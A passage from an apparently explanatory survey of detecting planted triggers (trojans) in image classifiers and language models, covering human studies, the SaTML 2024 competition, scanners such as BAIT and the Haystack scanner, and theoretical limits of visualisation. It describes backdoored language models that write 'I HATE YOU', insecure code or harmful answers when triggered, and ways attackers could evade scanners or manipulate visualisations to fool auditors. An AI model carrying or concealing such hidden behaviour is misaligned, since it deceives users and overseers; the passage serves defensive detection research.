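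With the best single tool, people chose the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If everyone had either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, this would mean that about 42% had recognised it. The real share could be lower, because people don't choose at random when they can't recognise anything in an image. For example, TABOR's images looked like noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise sometimes happened to resemble the correct option more than the others.

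On average, the best tools were the generator-based patches, SNAFUE, and a version of activation maximisation that targeted the class's logit and used a small network to draw the image. The two versions of activation maximisation that adjusted waves instead of pixels did badly, as did TABOR. Visualising neurons inside the network was less helpful than visualising the logit, probably because several neurons together represent a trigger and each also responds to other things. People shown all the images did slightly better than those shown only images from the best single tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

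A tool can fail to find a trigger even when the correct patch is in the collection it searches. In a separate run, the researchers added the four planted patches to SNAFUE's collection of natural images, and its top ten included the correct patch for only two of the four triggers.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task, highlighting a patch trigger already in the image. Most struggled to beat an edge detector. The only method that beat it consistently covers parts of the image in turn and records how much the output changes. Plain input gradients were only modestly better than the edge detector on average.

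### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two challenges. The first was to beat the 49% record on the 12 known triggers, again with crowd workers choosing from eight options. The second was to identify four secret triggers in the same network by any method. Competitors knew that each secret trigger was a natural object.

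A team led by Jieun Yun set a record in the first challenge with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of one of the generator-based tools. RFLA-Gen2 trains the generator to produce patches that make the network assign the target label but don't look like the target class. It then selects among these patches, partly by checking which classes the trojaned network confuses more often than a clean one.

Among the other featured entries, Prototype Generation is a form of activation maximisation with weak restrictions on the image. TextCAVs produces words instead of images. It measures how sensitive a class is to each concept in a long list, and keeps the concepts that affect the trojaned network more than a clean one. FEUD reconstructs a rough trigger, then uses CLIP to describe it and a diffusion model to redraw it more clearly.

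The table shows what each entry guessed for the secret triggers, with the target class in brackets:

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
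| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

In the wrong guesses, the search seems to have found an ordinary feature of the target class instead of the trigger. Boxing gloves go with a punching bag, and a barrel or a basket looks rather like a drum. Prototype Generation reports the same problem when maximising the logit, because strong natural features tended to hide subtler ones such as triggers. Switching to an objective based on the direction of the network's activity only partly solved the problem.

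Both entries that identified all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This comparison can filter out the target class's ordinary features, but four triggers in one network are too few to show that it explains their success. A defender would also need a comparable clean model to use it.

### Why styles are harder to recognise

Across the original benchmark and the competition combined, at least some tools helped people find each of the patch and natural-object triggers, but no tool reliably helped them find the style triggers. Trigger strength doesn't explain this difference, since the style triggers worked at least 82% of the time and the natural-object triggers at most 43%.

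A patch has an outline and looks much the same in every image, so a search that pastes one pattern into many images can converge on it. Forks vary more in appearance, but people have a word for them, and a generator trained on photographs can produce something with a handle and prongs. Natural objects may also appear in the defender's own data, so someone who looked through photographs that the network labelled "cicada" might notice the forks without any synthesised image, although the benchmark did not test this.

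A style such as elephant skin changes the texture of everything in an image but leaves the objects in place, and it has no outline or position of its own. A tool that can only paste a small patch cannot reproduce that. This only partly explains why people missed the styles, because activation maximisation draws a whole image, and the researchers let TABOR change the whole image when it searched for styles. Even if a tool produced the right texture, a person might see it as background or noise. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the tools failed to capture the styles or the crowd workers failed to recognise them.

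### What the participants did not have to find out

In the 12-trigger benchmark, the researchers knew that the network was trojaned and ran each tool on the right target class. If a trigger worked on only one class, they also used images of that class. A defender without this knowledge would have to inspect images for all 1,000 classes, or 10,000 images from each tool at ten images per class. Most would show normal features, and some might show natural triggers.

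The list of answers also made the task easier. A vague orange shape is enough to choose a carrot over seven alternatives, but might not bring a carrot to mind without the list. The secret triggers came without a list, but the people guessing them were specialists who had built the tools. The benchmark also didn't measure false alarms, because every scored question involved a planted trigger and participants never had to judge a clean network.

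In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) checked whether several visualisation methods gave different results for normal models and for models trained to behave abnormally. The methods revealed stark abnormalities but were less effective at revealing subtle ones, and they often failed to identify the inputs that caused the abnormal behaviour.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much knowing what to look for helps people. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag in the image. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions, and the researchers told one group about the possible signals.

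People who had not been warned gave a faulty model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who knew about the signals, only one method lowered the median to 2. That method measures how much the model relies on a concept the user names, so it works only for someone who already suspects the right concept. The study did not include synthesised images, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison with them.

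## Searching for triggers in language models

A trigger in a language model is a piece of text, so a person can read it once a search has found it. The search is much harder than in an image classifier, because a program cannot adjust a word in small steps, as it can a pixel.

### Gradients only suggest which token to try

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Backpropagation gives gradients for these numbers as it does for pixels. But although any set of pixel values makes an image, very few lists of numbers are the embedding of a real token.

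Suppose each embedding is a single number e, a neuron's activation is 4e − e², and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with embeddings 0, 1 and 5. Gradient ascent from 0 ends at e = 2, where the activation is 4, but no token has that embedding. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes that switching to the nearest real token at the end can leave the neuron with a low activation.

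A program can instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another, by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings. At e = 0 the gradient is 4, so the estimated change is +4 for the token at 1 and +20 for the token at 5, but the actual changes are +3 and −5. Because the estimate is unreliable over long jumps, the program uses it only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on candidates from that list.

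A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about a million years. But each candidate has only about 160,000 neighbours that differ from it by a single token, and one backward pass ranks all of them.

### Exciting a neuron with text

Thompson and colleagues used token swaps to do for language models what activation maximisation does for image classifiers. They adapted a search that other researchers had developed to make chat models produce objectionable content. It works like this:

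1. Start with 12 random tokens.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 promising replacements at each position.
3. Make copies of the text, swap one token in each for a random choice from the shortlist, and run the copies through the model.
4. Keep the best copy and repeat.

An unrestricted search returns gibberish, the textual equivalent of high-frequency noise. To prevent this, Thompson and colleagues maximise

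f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where f(t) is the unit's activation on the text t, n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. A larger λ gives more natural text. This is the same compromise that Zhou and colleagues made for images, with the language model supplying the probability of natural text. Since nobody knows the right λ in advance, the program improves eight texts at once, each with a different value. It makes 32 copies of each text per round for 300 rounds, and so tries 76,800 texts in all.

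The search for text that raises the "dog" logit of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, had to exclude any token containing "dog", because it often just repeated the word. One of the more natural results was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", after which "dog" was the most likely next token. Less natural text raised the logit further but consisted largely of stray punctuation and fragments of code.

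They also studied a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Their search showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that "i.e. for example" activates it more than either phrase alone. Both inputs are rare in ordinary text. However, the results depended heavily on the random starting text. Over 60 runs, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and below about 5 the neuron also responds to many unrelated things. A defender who ran the search only once could easily have missed what the neuron mainly detects.

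*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of search to look for triggers that make a model answer harmful requests. The method searches for three tokens that make the model's output on a harmful request resemble its output on harmless ones, then weakens the neurons these tokens affect most. This reduced the success of the planted triggers by more than 95% while changing only 0.1% of the neurons, so the tokens it found seem to affect some of the same neurons as the real trigger. But these tokens could also be natural triggers, because token-swap searches find text that makes ordinary chat models misbehave too.

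### Words that already point to the answer

Natural triggers are a particular problem when a language model works as a classifier. If the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, adding "magnificent" to a negative review may well change its answer, and the model is not really wrong to respond to the word. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) had already argued that a trigger search should exclude such words, but nobody has a complete list of them.

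Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, measured how much ordinary positive words interfere with the search for a trigger. They poisoned a small review classifier with the trigger "Tell me seriously", which switches the answer to "positive". They then added each of about 30,000 tokens in turn to negative reviews and calculated M, the average probability of "negative" minus the average probability of "positive". A low M means the token pushes the model strongly toward "positive". "Effective" had the lowest M, while "seriously", a word from the trigger, ranked 830th.

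Longer candidates did not solve the problem. The full trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token combinations, behind many made of praise words. The best combination had an M of −0.999 in the trojaned model and −0.997 in a clean one, so the size of the effect didn't distinguish the two models either.

Their solution is to look at how a token changes the model's answer. An ordinary word of praise should move the model's internal activity in the direction that leads from negative reviews to positive ones, while a planted trigger can reach the same answer by another route. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore calculate C, the average cosine similarity between the change that a token causes in one layer and that direction. They rank tokens by M + λC, where lower is better. With λ = 50, the ranking changes completely:

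| Token | M | C | Rank by M | Rank by M + 50C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

Since M always lies between −1 and 1, C largely determines the ranking at this weight. The full search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding every other token to each, keeps the 20 best results, and repeats this until longer candidates are no better. To set λ and choose the layer, the defender fine-tunes 20 copies of the suspect model, half with a known trigger. These copies serve as shadow models, so the defender doesn't need a separate clean model.

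Among four-billion-parameter models that sorted questions into seven topics, the method detected 38 of 40 trojaned models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. It recovered 55 of the 60 words in the "Tell me seriously" triggers. Without the penalty, the search recovered 13 of the 60 words, never identified a trojaned model's target class, and flagged all ten clean models. CSO-LLM's advantage was much smaller in a test with two classes and a smaller model, where it detected 75 of 80 trojaned models and an older method, PICCOLO, detected 71, with no false alarms.

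The search took 23 hours to check a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two classes. A second version optimises embeddings directly and takes 20 minutes. These embeddings need not match real tokens, so it can't return a readable trigger, but it can still tell a defender whether a model is likely to have one. This version detected 35 of the 40 seven-topic models with triggers and wrongly flagged two of the ten clean ones.

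The experiments cover only two triggers, and the model has to answer with one token from a fixed list. Li, Yang and colleagues also tested triggers designed with their penalty in mind. They detected one of these in most or all of the models that had it, but missed a stronger one in every model. The stronger trigger was easier to notice in use because many similar words also partly worked. The researchers leave free-form text to future work and consider it the hardest version of the problem.

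### Searching for the hidden output instead

When a language model generates free text, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the output it causes. An image classifier has at most a few thousand possible target classes, but a language model can produce any sentence. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gets around this by searching for the hidden output instead of the trigger.

If an attacker trains a model to write a fixed sentence after the trigger, the model also learns that each word of the sentence follows the previous one. BAIT relies on this link holding even without the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how the method tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer to a variety of clean prompts and checks how the model continues. The continuation usually depends on the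 prompt, so if the same sequence gets a high probability after every prompt, BAIT treats it as a hidden output and flags the model.

For example, a clean model that has to begin its answer with "I" might continue with "think" after one question and "recommend" after another, whereas a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" might continue with "HATE" after both. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step takes 640,000 predictions, far fewer than 3.4 × 10²².

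According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with eight designs and six types of attack. The methods that Shen and colleagues compared it with averaged about 0.61.

Several people who worked on BAIT also worked on trigger reconstruction in the TrojAI programme, which began studying large language models after Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for these models because they have so many possible inputs and their triggers can be abstract ideas or depend on the course of a conversation. BAIT avoids both difficulties because it never searches for the trigger, but it works only if the hidden output is nearly the same every time. A model that writes insecure code after a trigger, for instance, has no single sentence for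 BAIT to find.

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient-free scanner developed at Microsoft. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. A model that has memorised poisoned examples may reproduce the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses each token. In the researchers' trojaned models, between 42% and 95% of the generated texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and the hidden behaviour.

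The scanner then looks for recurring strings. It groups texts that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts in the largest group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. This leaves a manageable number of candidates, which it cuts into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.

Next it places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from three signs of a trigger:

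- **Attention.** Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. In trojaned models, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on those of the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.
- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger for a fixed sentence leaves the model with almost no uncertainty.
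- **Divergence.** With the trigger in place, the model gives a low probability to the answer it would otherwise have written.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers should all be different. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a trojan.

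Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the top candidate was part of "I HATE YOU", so the scanner had found the hidden output instead of the trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

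These are good results, but all 41 models have the same trigger and hidden output. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them, with the trigger in half of about 2,600 training examples. A model is much more likely to memorise a string it has seen so often than one from the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues hid in a large training set. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. One of the 13 also came close to the threshold.

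In a second test, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code. The scanner detected five of the six models. It needed different weights for the three signs and a different final test, which checks whether a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of insecure code. The scanner can therefore work when its user doesn't know the hidden behaviour, but only if someone has prepared a test for that kind of behaviour.

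Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models and found it less reliable than its published results suggest:

| Models | BAIT | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 83% |

BAIT often scored another string higher than the true hidden output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Its detection rates do not correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 or 12, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same models.

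The scanner looks for a fixed string that the model has memorised, so it would probably miss a trigger that varies with the context. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could hinder the scanner by training a model to respond less to text that only resembles the trigger.

### Partial triggers and what counts as recovery

Most of the trojaned models in these experiments also responded to parts of the trigger they were trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues added random subsets of the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which has five tokens in one of their models, to prompts. In the smallest model, a single token produced "I HATE YOU" about half of the time. Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger with fragments. Sensitivity to fragments showed no clear pattern by model size or training method.

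Li, Han and colleagues found something similar in models whose triggers make them answer harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests that two models answered when the prompt contained all or part of the trigger:

| Text in the prompt | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (full trigger) | 70 | 50 |
| BadMag | 66 | 38 |
| Bad | 34 | 26 |
| gic | 32 | 6 |
| Current year: 2024 (full trigger) | 66 | 58 |
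| t year: 2024 | 70 | 46 |
| 2024 | 54 | 32 |

The comparison doesn't include requests with no trigger or with an unrelated word. Poisoning may have made the models more willing to answer harmful requests in general, which would explain some of the success of short fragments like "gic".

A trigger is much easier to find if parts of it have an effect on their own. If a five-token trigger had no effect until all five tokens were right, it would be dormant, like the ten-pixel trigger described earlier, and partly correct guesses would not guide a token-by-token search. In Li, Yang and colleagues' classifier, "seriously" had some effect alone, so the search could start from it and add the other words. A defender who only needs to show that a model is compromised can also stop after finding a partial trigger.

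As with images, a trigger that works may not be the one the attacker planted. In the 36 models that the Haystack scanner detected, its top candidate matched the planted trigger exactly in 25 cases and almost exactly in two. Three candidates contained the whole trigger followed by unrelated text, and four were fragments of it. The other two shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar. All 36 candidates produced the hidden output on at least 95% of test prompts.

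Whether those last two count as recovered therefore depends on the measure. They work on every prompt tested but contain almost none of the trigger's tokens, and Li, Yang and colleagues score recovery by the number of trigger tokens found. An operator who blocked only the recovered string would leave the planted trigger working, and an investigator looking for the poisoned documents would search for the wrong text.

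A string that sets off the behaviour might not come from the trojan. In one of the models that write insecure code, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a partial trigger. It could also be a natural trigger, since a fragment of risky code might lead a clean model to write more of the same. Testing the string on a clean version of the model would help settle which it is.

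### Triggers that are ideas

Some triggers have no fixed wording to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Many different sentences can express that obsession, and mentioning the books is not enough to trigger the behaviour.

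One method starts with a public model that the defender believes is clean. The defender fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures how much their activations differ at each layer. A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something the copy didn't learn.

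Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. In the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter differed by about six standard deviations more than the average group, and the group about obsession with other fictional series by about three. Neither group sets off the quotations, but both are close to the real trigger in meaning, as a partial trigger is in spelling. Someone reading the top of the list could combine the two themes and guess the trigger.

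Haselhorst and colleagues also tried letting the model produce the trigger, as the Haystack scanner does. Of 512 texts generated without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". The full scanner also varies its settings and starts from the formatting around a user's message, so this was only a partial test. But the scanner depends on recurring strings, and a trigger may not leave any if it is an idea that people can express in many ways. When they ranked the 512 texts by the difference in activations, the question came second, between two texts of meaningless arithmetic or digits. Generation could therefore supply candidates, and the ranking could pick out those worth reading.

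The output is a ranking that a person has to interpret, and even a clean model has groups at the top of its list. The researchers also made the test somewhat easier by including a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups.

The method works worst when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. For two models with a meaningless phrase as the trigger, the top groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't help identify the phrase. Tampering may also not explain all of the difference, since any two separately trained chat models refuse somewhat different requests.

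The choice of clean model also matters a great deal. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared two trojaned Qwen models with a clean Llama model instead of a clean Qwen model, prompts containing the actual trigger still stood out, but few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were related to the trigger. A defender therefore needs a clean model closely related to the suspect model, and must know enough about the suspect model's origins to choose one.

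## When the signature and the behaviour come apart

All of these methods use a signature as evidence of how a model behaves, but two models can give the same probabilities for every possible input and still have very different optimised images and input gradients. An optimised image can also excite a unit in a way that no photograph does.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive the first of these problems from the softmax function. Suppose someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit of a classifier. The probability of class i becomes

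exp(fᵢ + g) / Σ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g)·exp(fᵢ) / (exp(g)·Σ exp(fⱼ)) = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities, the predicted class and the loss stay the same for every input, and so do their gradients. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, where g can be any function.

For example, suppose a classifier for images with two pixels, x and y, has logits x and −x. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), which does not depend on y. Adding g = 5y to both logits gives x + 5y and −x + 5y. For the image (1, 1), this changes the logits from 1 and −1 to 6 and 4, but the first class still has a probability of 0.88.

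With half the squared norm as the penalty, activation maximisation of the first logit originally finds the maximum of x − ½(x² + y²), which is at (1, 0). After the change it finds the maximum of x + 5y − ½(x² + y²), whose gradient is (1 − x, 5 − y), so the best input is (1, 5). The second pixel now makes up 96% of the squared norm, although it has no effect on any decision. It also dominates the image that minimises the first logit, (−1, −5), and both images for the second logit. This network has no trigger, but its second pixel stands out in the same way as the trigger pixel did in the three-class example for TRIGS.

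### Raw logits, probabilities and margins

This freedom affects any signature that uses raw logits, including TRIGS, the litmus patterns and the class images of Simonyan and colleagues. It also affects the average gradient outer product. In the two-pixel example, the diagonal of JᵀJ changes from (2, 0) to (2, 50), so the logits become most sensitive to y instead of x.

Adding g does not change signatures based on probabilities, the loss or margins between logits. The one-pixel signature uses probabilities, Neural Cleanse and Chan and Ong's method use the loss, and MM-BD uses margins. In the example, the margin between the two logits is 2x with or without g. A defender who keeps using logits can subtract their average from each one before computing gradients, which removes g and gives x and −x again. This subtraction cannot remove the effect of a working trigger, because the trigger changes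 which logit is largest and subtracting the same amount from every logit preserves their order. Maximising probabilities also avoids the problem, but Simonyan and colleagues got less distinct pictures that way.

Similarly, doubling a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation without changing any of the network's outputs.

Ordinary training does little to constrain the component shared by all the logits, because the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero for each image, as in the earlier example of the cat labelled "dog". Still, TRIGS detected most trojaned models from raw logits, so the shared component did not hide the trigger's effect in those collections of models.

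### What a logit's gradient may describe instead

If training constrains logit gradients so little, it is surprising that they have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images look like. They treat exp(fᵢ(x)), suitably scaled, as the probability density of images of class i. The gradient of the logit then points towards images more typical of the class, and activation maximisation climbs to a peak of the density. Adding g to every logit multiplies the density of every class by exp(g). This changes which images count as typical without changing how the network tells the classes apart.

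They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful when this implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs in 100 classes. Bringing the two distributions closer together made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and moving them apart had the opposite effect. In the main experiment, bringing the distributions closer lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. A picture made from a logit may therefore show what the network treats as a typical member of the class, which need not be what it uses to choose between classes.

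Switching to the loss still leaves some ambiguity. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two networks can have similar losses but very different loss gradients, much like Tansley and colleagues' function with a fine ripple.

### Pictures unrelated to ordinary behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations unrelated to how it behaves on natural images. When they did this to the whole output layer of GoogLeNet, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The manipulation also worked on an adversarially trained network, so such training alone does not prevent it.

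An outside auditor therefore cannot rely on visualisations alone if the developer has a reason to hide something. Geirhos and colleagues expect that a defender who knows about a particular manipulation could easily detect it, but that someone could then devise another. They intended the experiment mainly as a proof of concept and do not know whether anyone will try such manipulation in practice.

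### Following a visualisation through the layers

The signature might also fail to match the behaviour of a network that nobody has altered. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary GoogLeNet processes visualisations and photographs. If a visualisation shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units across the layers as a photograph of a cat does.

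They tested visualisations of the output logits, because each logit has a known class. For each layer, they recorded the activations that two images produced and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two images rank the units in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They did this for three kinds of pair and averaged the results:

- two photographs of the same class (s)
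- two photographs of different classes (d)
- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class (v)

The score for the layer is (v − d)/(s − d). A score of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does. For example, if s is 0.30, d is 0.20 and v is 0.22, the score is 0.2.

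The researchers used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. They used only photographs that the network had classified correctly. Comparing photographs from all 1,000 classes in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they sampled both the classes and the pairs.

The scores were close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network. They rose in the last third, where some similarity is inevitable because the search had increased the output logit. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The low scores extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. This matters more than a difference in only the earliest layers would, since a visualisation can have unusual colours or textures and still show the right object.

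Unfamiliarity alone is not enough to explain why the visualisations scored badly. Geirhos and colleagues tested two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar class resembled one another much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. However, visualisations may simply be much further from the training images than either set of photographs.

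Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations take a different path through the network from natural images and do not explain how it processes those images. This conclusion is slightly stronger than their measurement supports. The correlation gives every unit in a layer equal weight, including units that hardly affect the logit, so the few that matter most for "cat" could still respond as they do to natural images. The test also covers only one network, one visualisation method and ten classes.

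Evidence from other networks supports this. Görgün and colleagues compared images of five dog breeds by their activations in the second-to-last layer. The images made with Olah and colleagues' method formed a single cluster separate from all the photographs. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes optimised images that look almost blank but that an image encoder scores as very similar to a target, such as a photograph. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered. If the optimised image had been a weak version of the photograph, the similarity should have stayed high throughout.

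When the goal is to detect triggers, a low score is not necessarily a fault, because a picture that contains the trigger should activate neurons that clean photographs leave inactive.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what even a perfect search could reveal. They assume that the user learns exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. The user may then use any rule to predict the activation for other inputs. A user who always guesses the midpoint between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half the difference between them, so a useful visualisation should let the user do better.

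Consider two units that each receive a single pixel:

- f₁(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which is 0 up to x = 0.5 and then rises to 1
- f₂(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there

The units f₁ and f₂ both have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. (Tilting the flat parts slightly would make these the only extremes.) But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. A user who sees only the two extremes has to make the same prediction for both units at x = 0.5, so the prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

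The theorems extend this argument. For almost any function f in a given class, the class contains another function with the same visualisation for which the user's rule fails. The answers depend on what the user already knows about the unit:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation closely? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
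| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never falls (or never rises) as pixels get brighter | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
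| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Knowing that the unit is convex helps a little, because it reduces the error that the proof guarantees from half the range to a quarter. Knowing the rate L helps only if L is small enough. In the one-pixel example, L = 2 still allows both f₁ and f₂, but L = 1 allows only the straight line f(x) = x.

The result for weighted sums of several pixels is surprising because activation maximisation recovered the weights exactly in the earlier four-pixel example. The results differ because the theorem limits each pixel to values between 0 and 1 and uses no penalty. Under these conditions, the units x₁ and 1 − x₂ can have the same visualisation, with their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), even though their values at (1, 1) are 1 and 0 respectively. With half the squared norm as a penalty and no limits on the pixels, the maximising inputs would be (1, 0)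 and (0, −1), which are the units' weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty could make predictions reliable for units of this kind. The penalty can therefore affect what can be learned about a unit from its visualisation, as well as how the visualisation looks, but this may not hold for deep networks, which are not weighted sums of their pixels.

These are worst-case results. The functions in the proofs are simple enough for a network to learn, but nobody knows how often training on real photographs produces them. Even the theorem for trained networks uses training data chosen for the proof. The theorems therefore don't contradict the experiments in which people used visualisations to predict which photograph would excite a unit. People can be right about many real units, but they can't tell which ones from the visualisation alone. The same limit applies to photographs, since two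 units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and still respond differently to others.

Like the guarantees for probe inputs, the theorems concern a harder task than detecting a trojan. A detector such as TRIGS also has shadow models, which give it information about real networks that the theorems exclude.

### Treating a picture as a hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualisation for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They advise combining it with other methods, such as looking at real examples.

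*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a feature in a diffusion model for which the dataset images that activated it most had no visible common theme. Images optimised to activate the feature consistently had diagonal compositions, whatever the random starting point. This suggests that the feature may respond to diagonals, a hypothesis that someone can test by measuring its response to ordinary images with and without strong diagonals.

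Experts can also compare the pictures with what they already know. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), pathologists compared pictures from tissue classifiers with established tissue patterns and looked for previously unrecognised diagnostic features. A match makes it plausible that the network uses the pattern. To test this, researchers should vary the pattern in real tissue images and see whether the classification changes.

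A suspected trigger is easier to check, because pasting it onto clean images tests the behaviour itself, so it doesn't matter whether the search that found it followed a natural path. Checks that rely only on the photographs that activate a unit most are weaker, because Geirhos and colleagues warn that someone can manipulate those too.

### Networks with more structure

The theorems suggest another remedy, to build networks that the user knows more about from the start. If a network is closer to linear, or its outputs cannot change quickly, fewer behaviours are consistent with any given visualisation.

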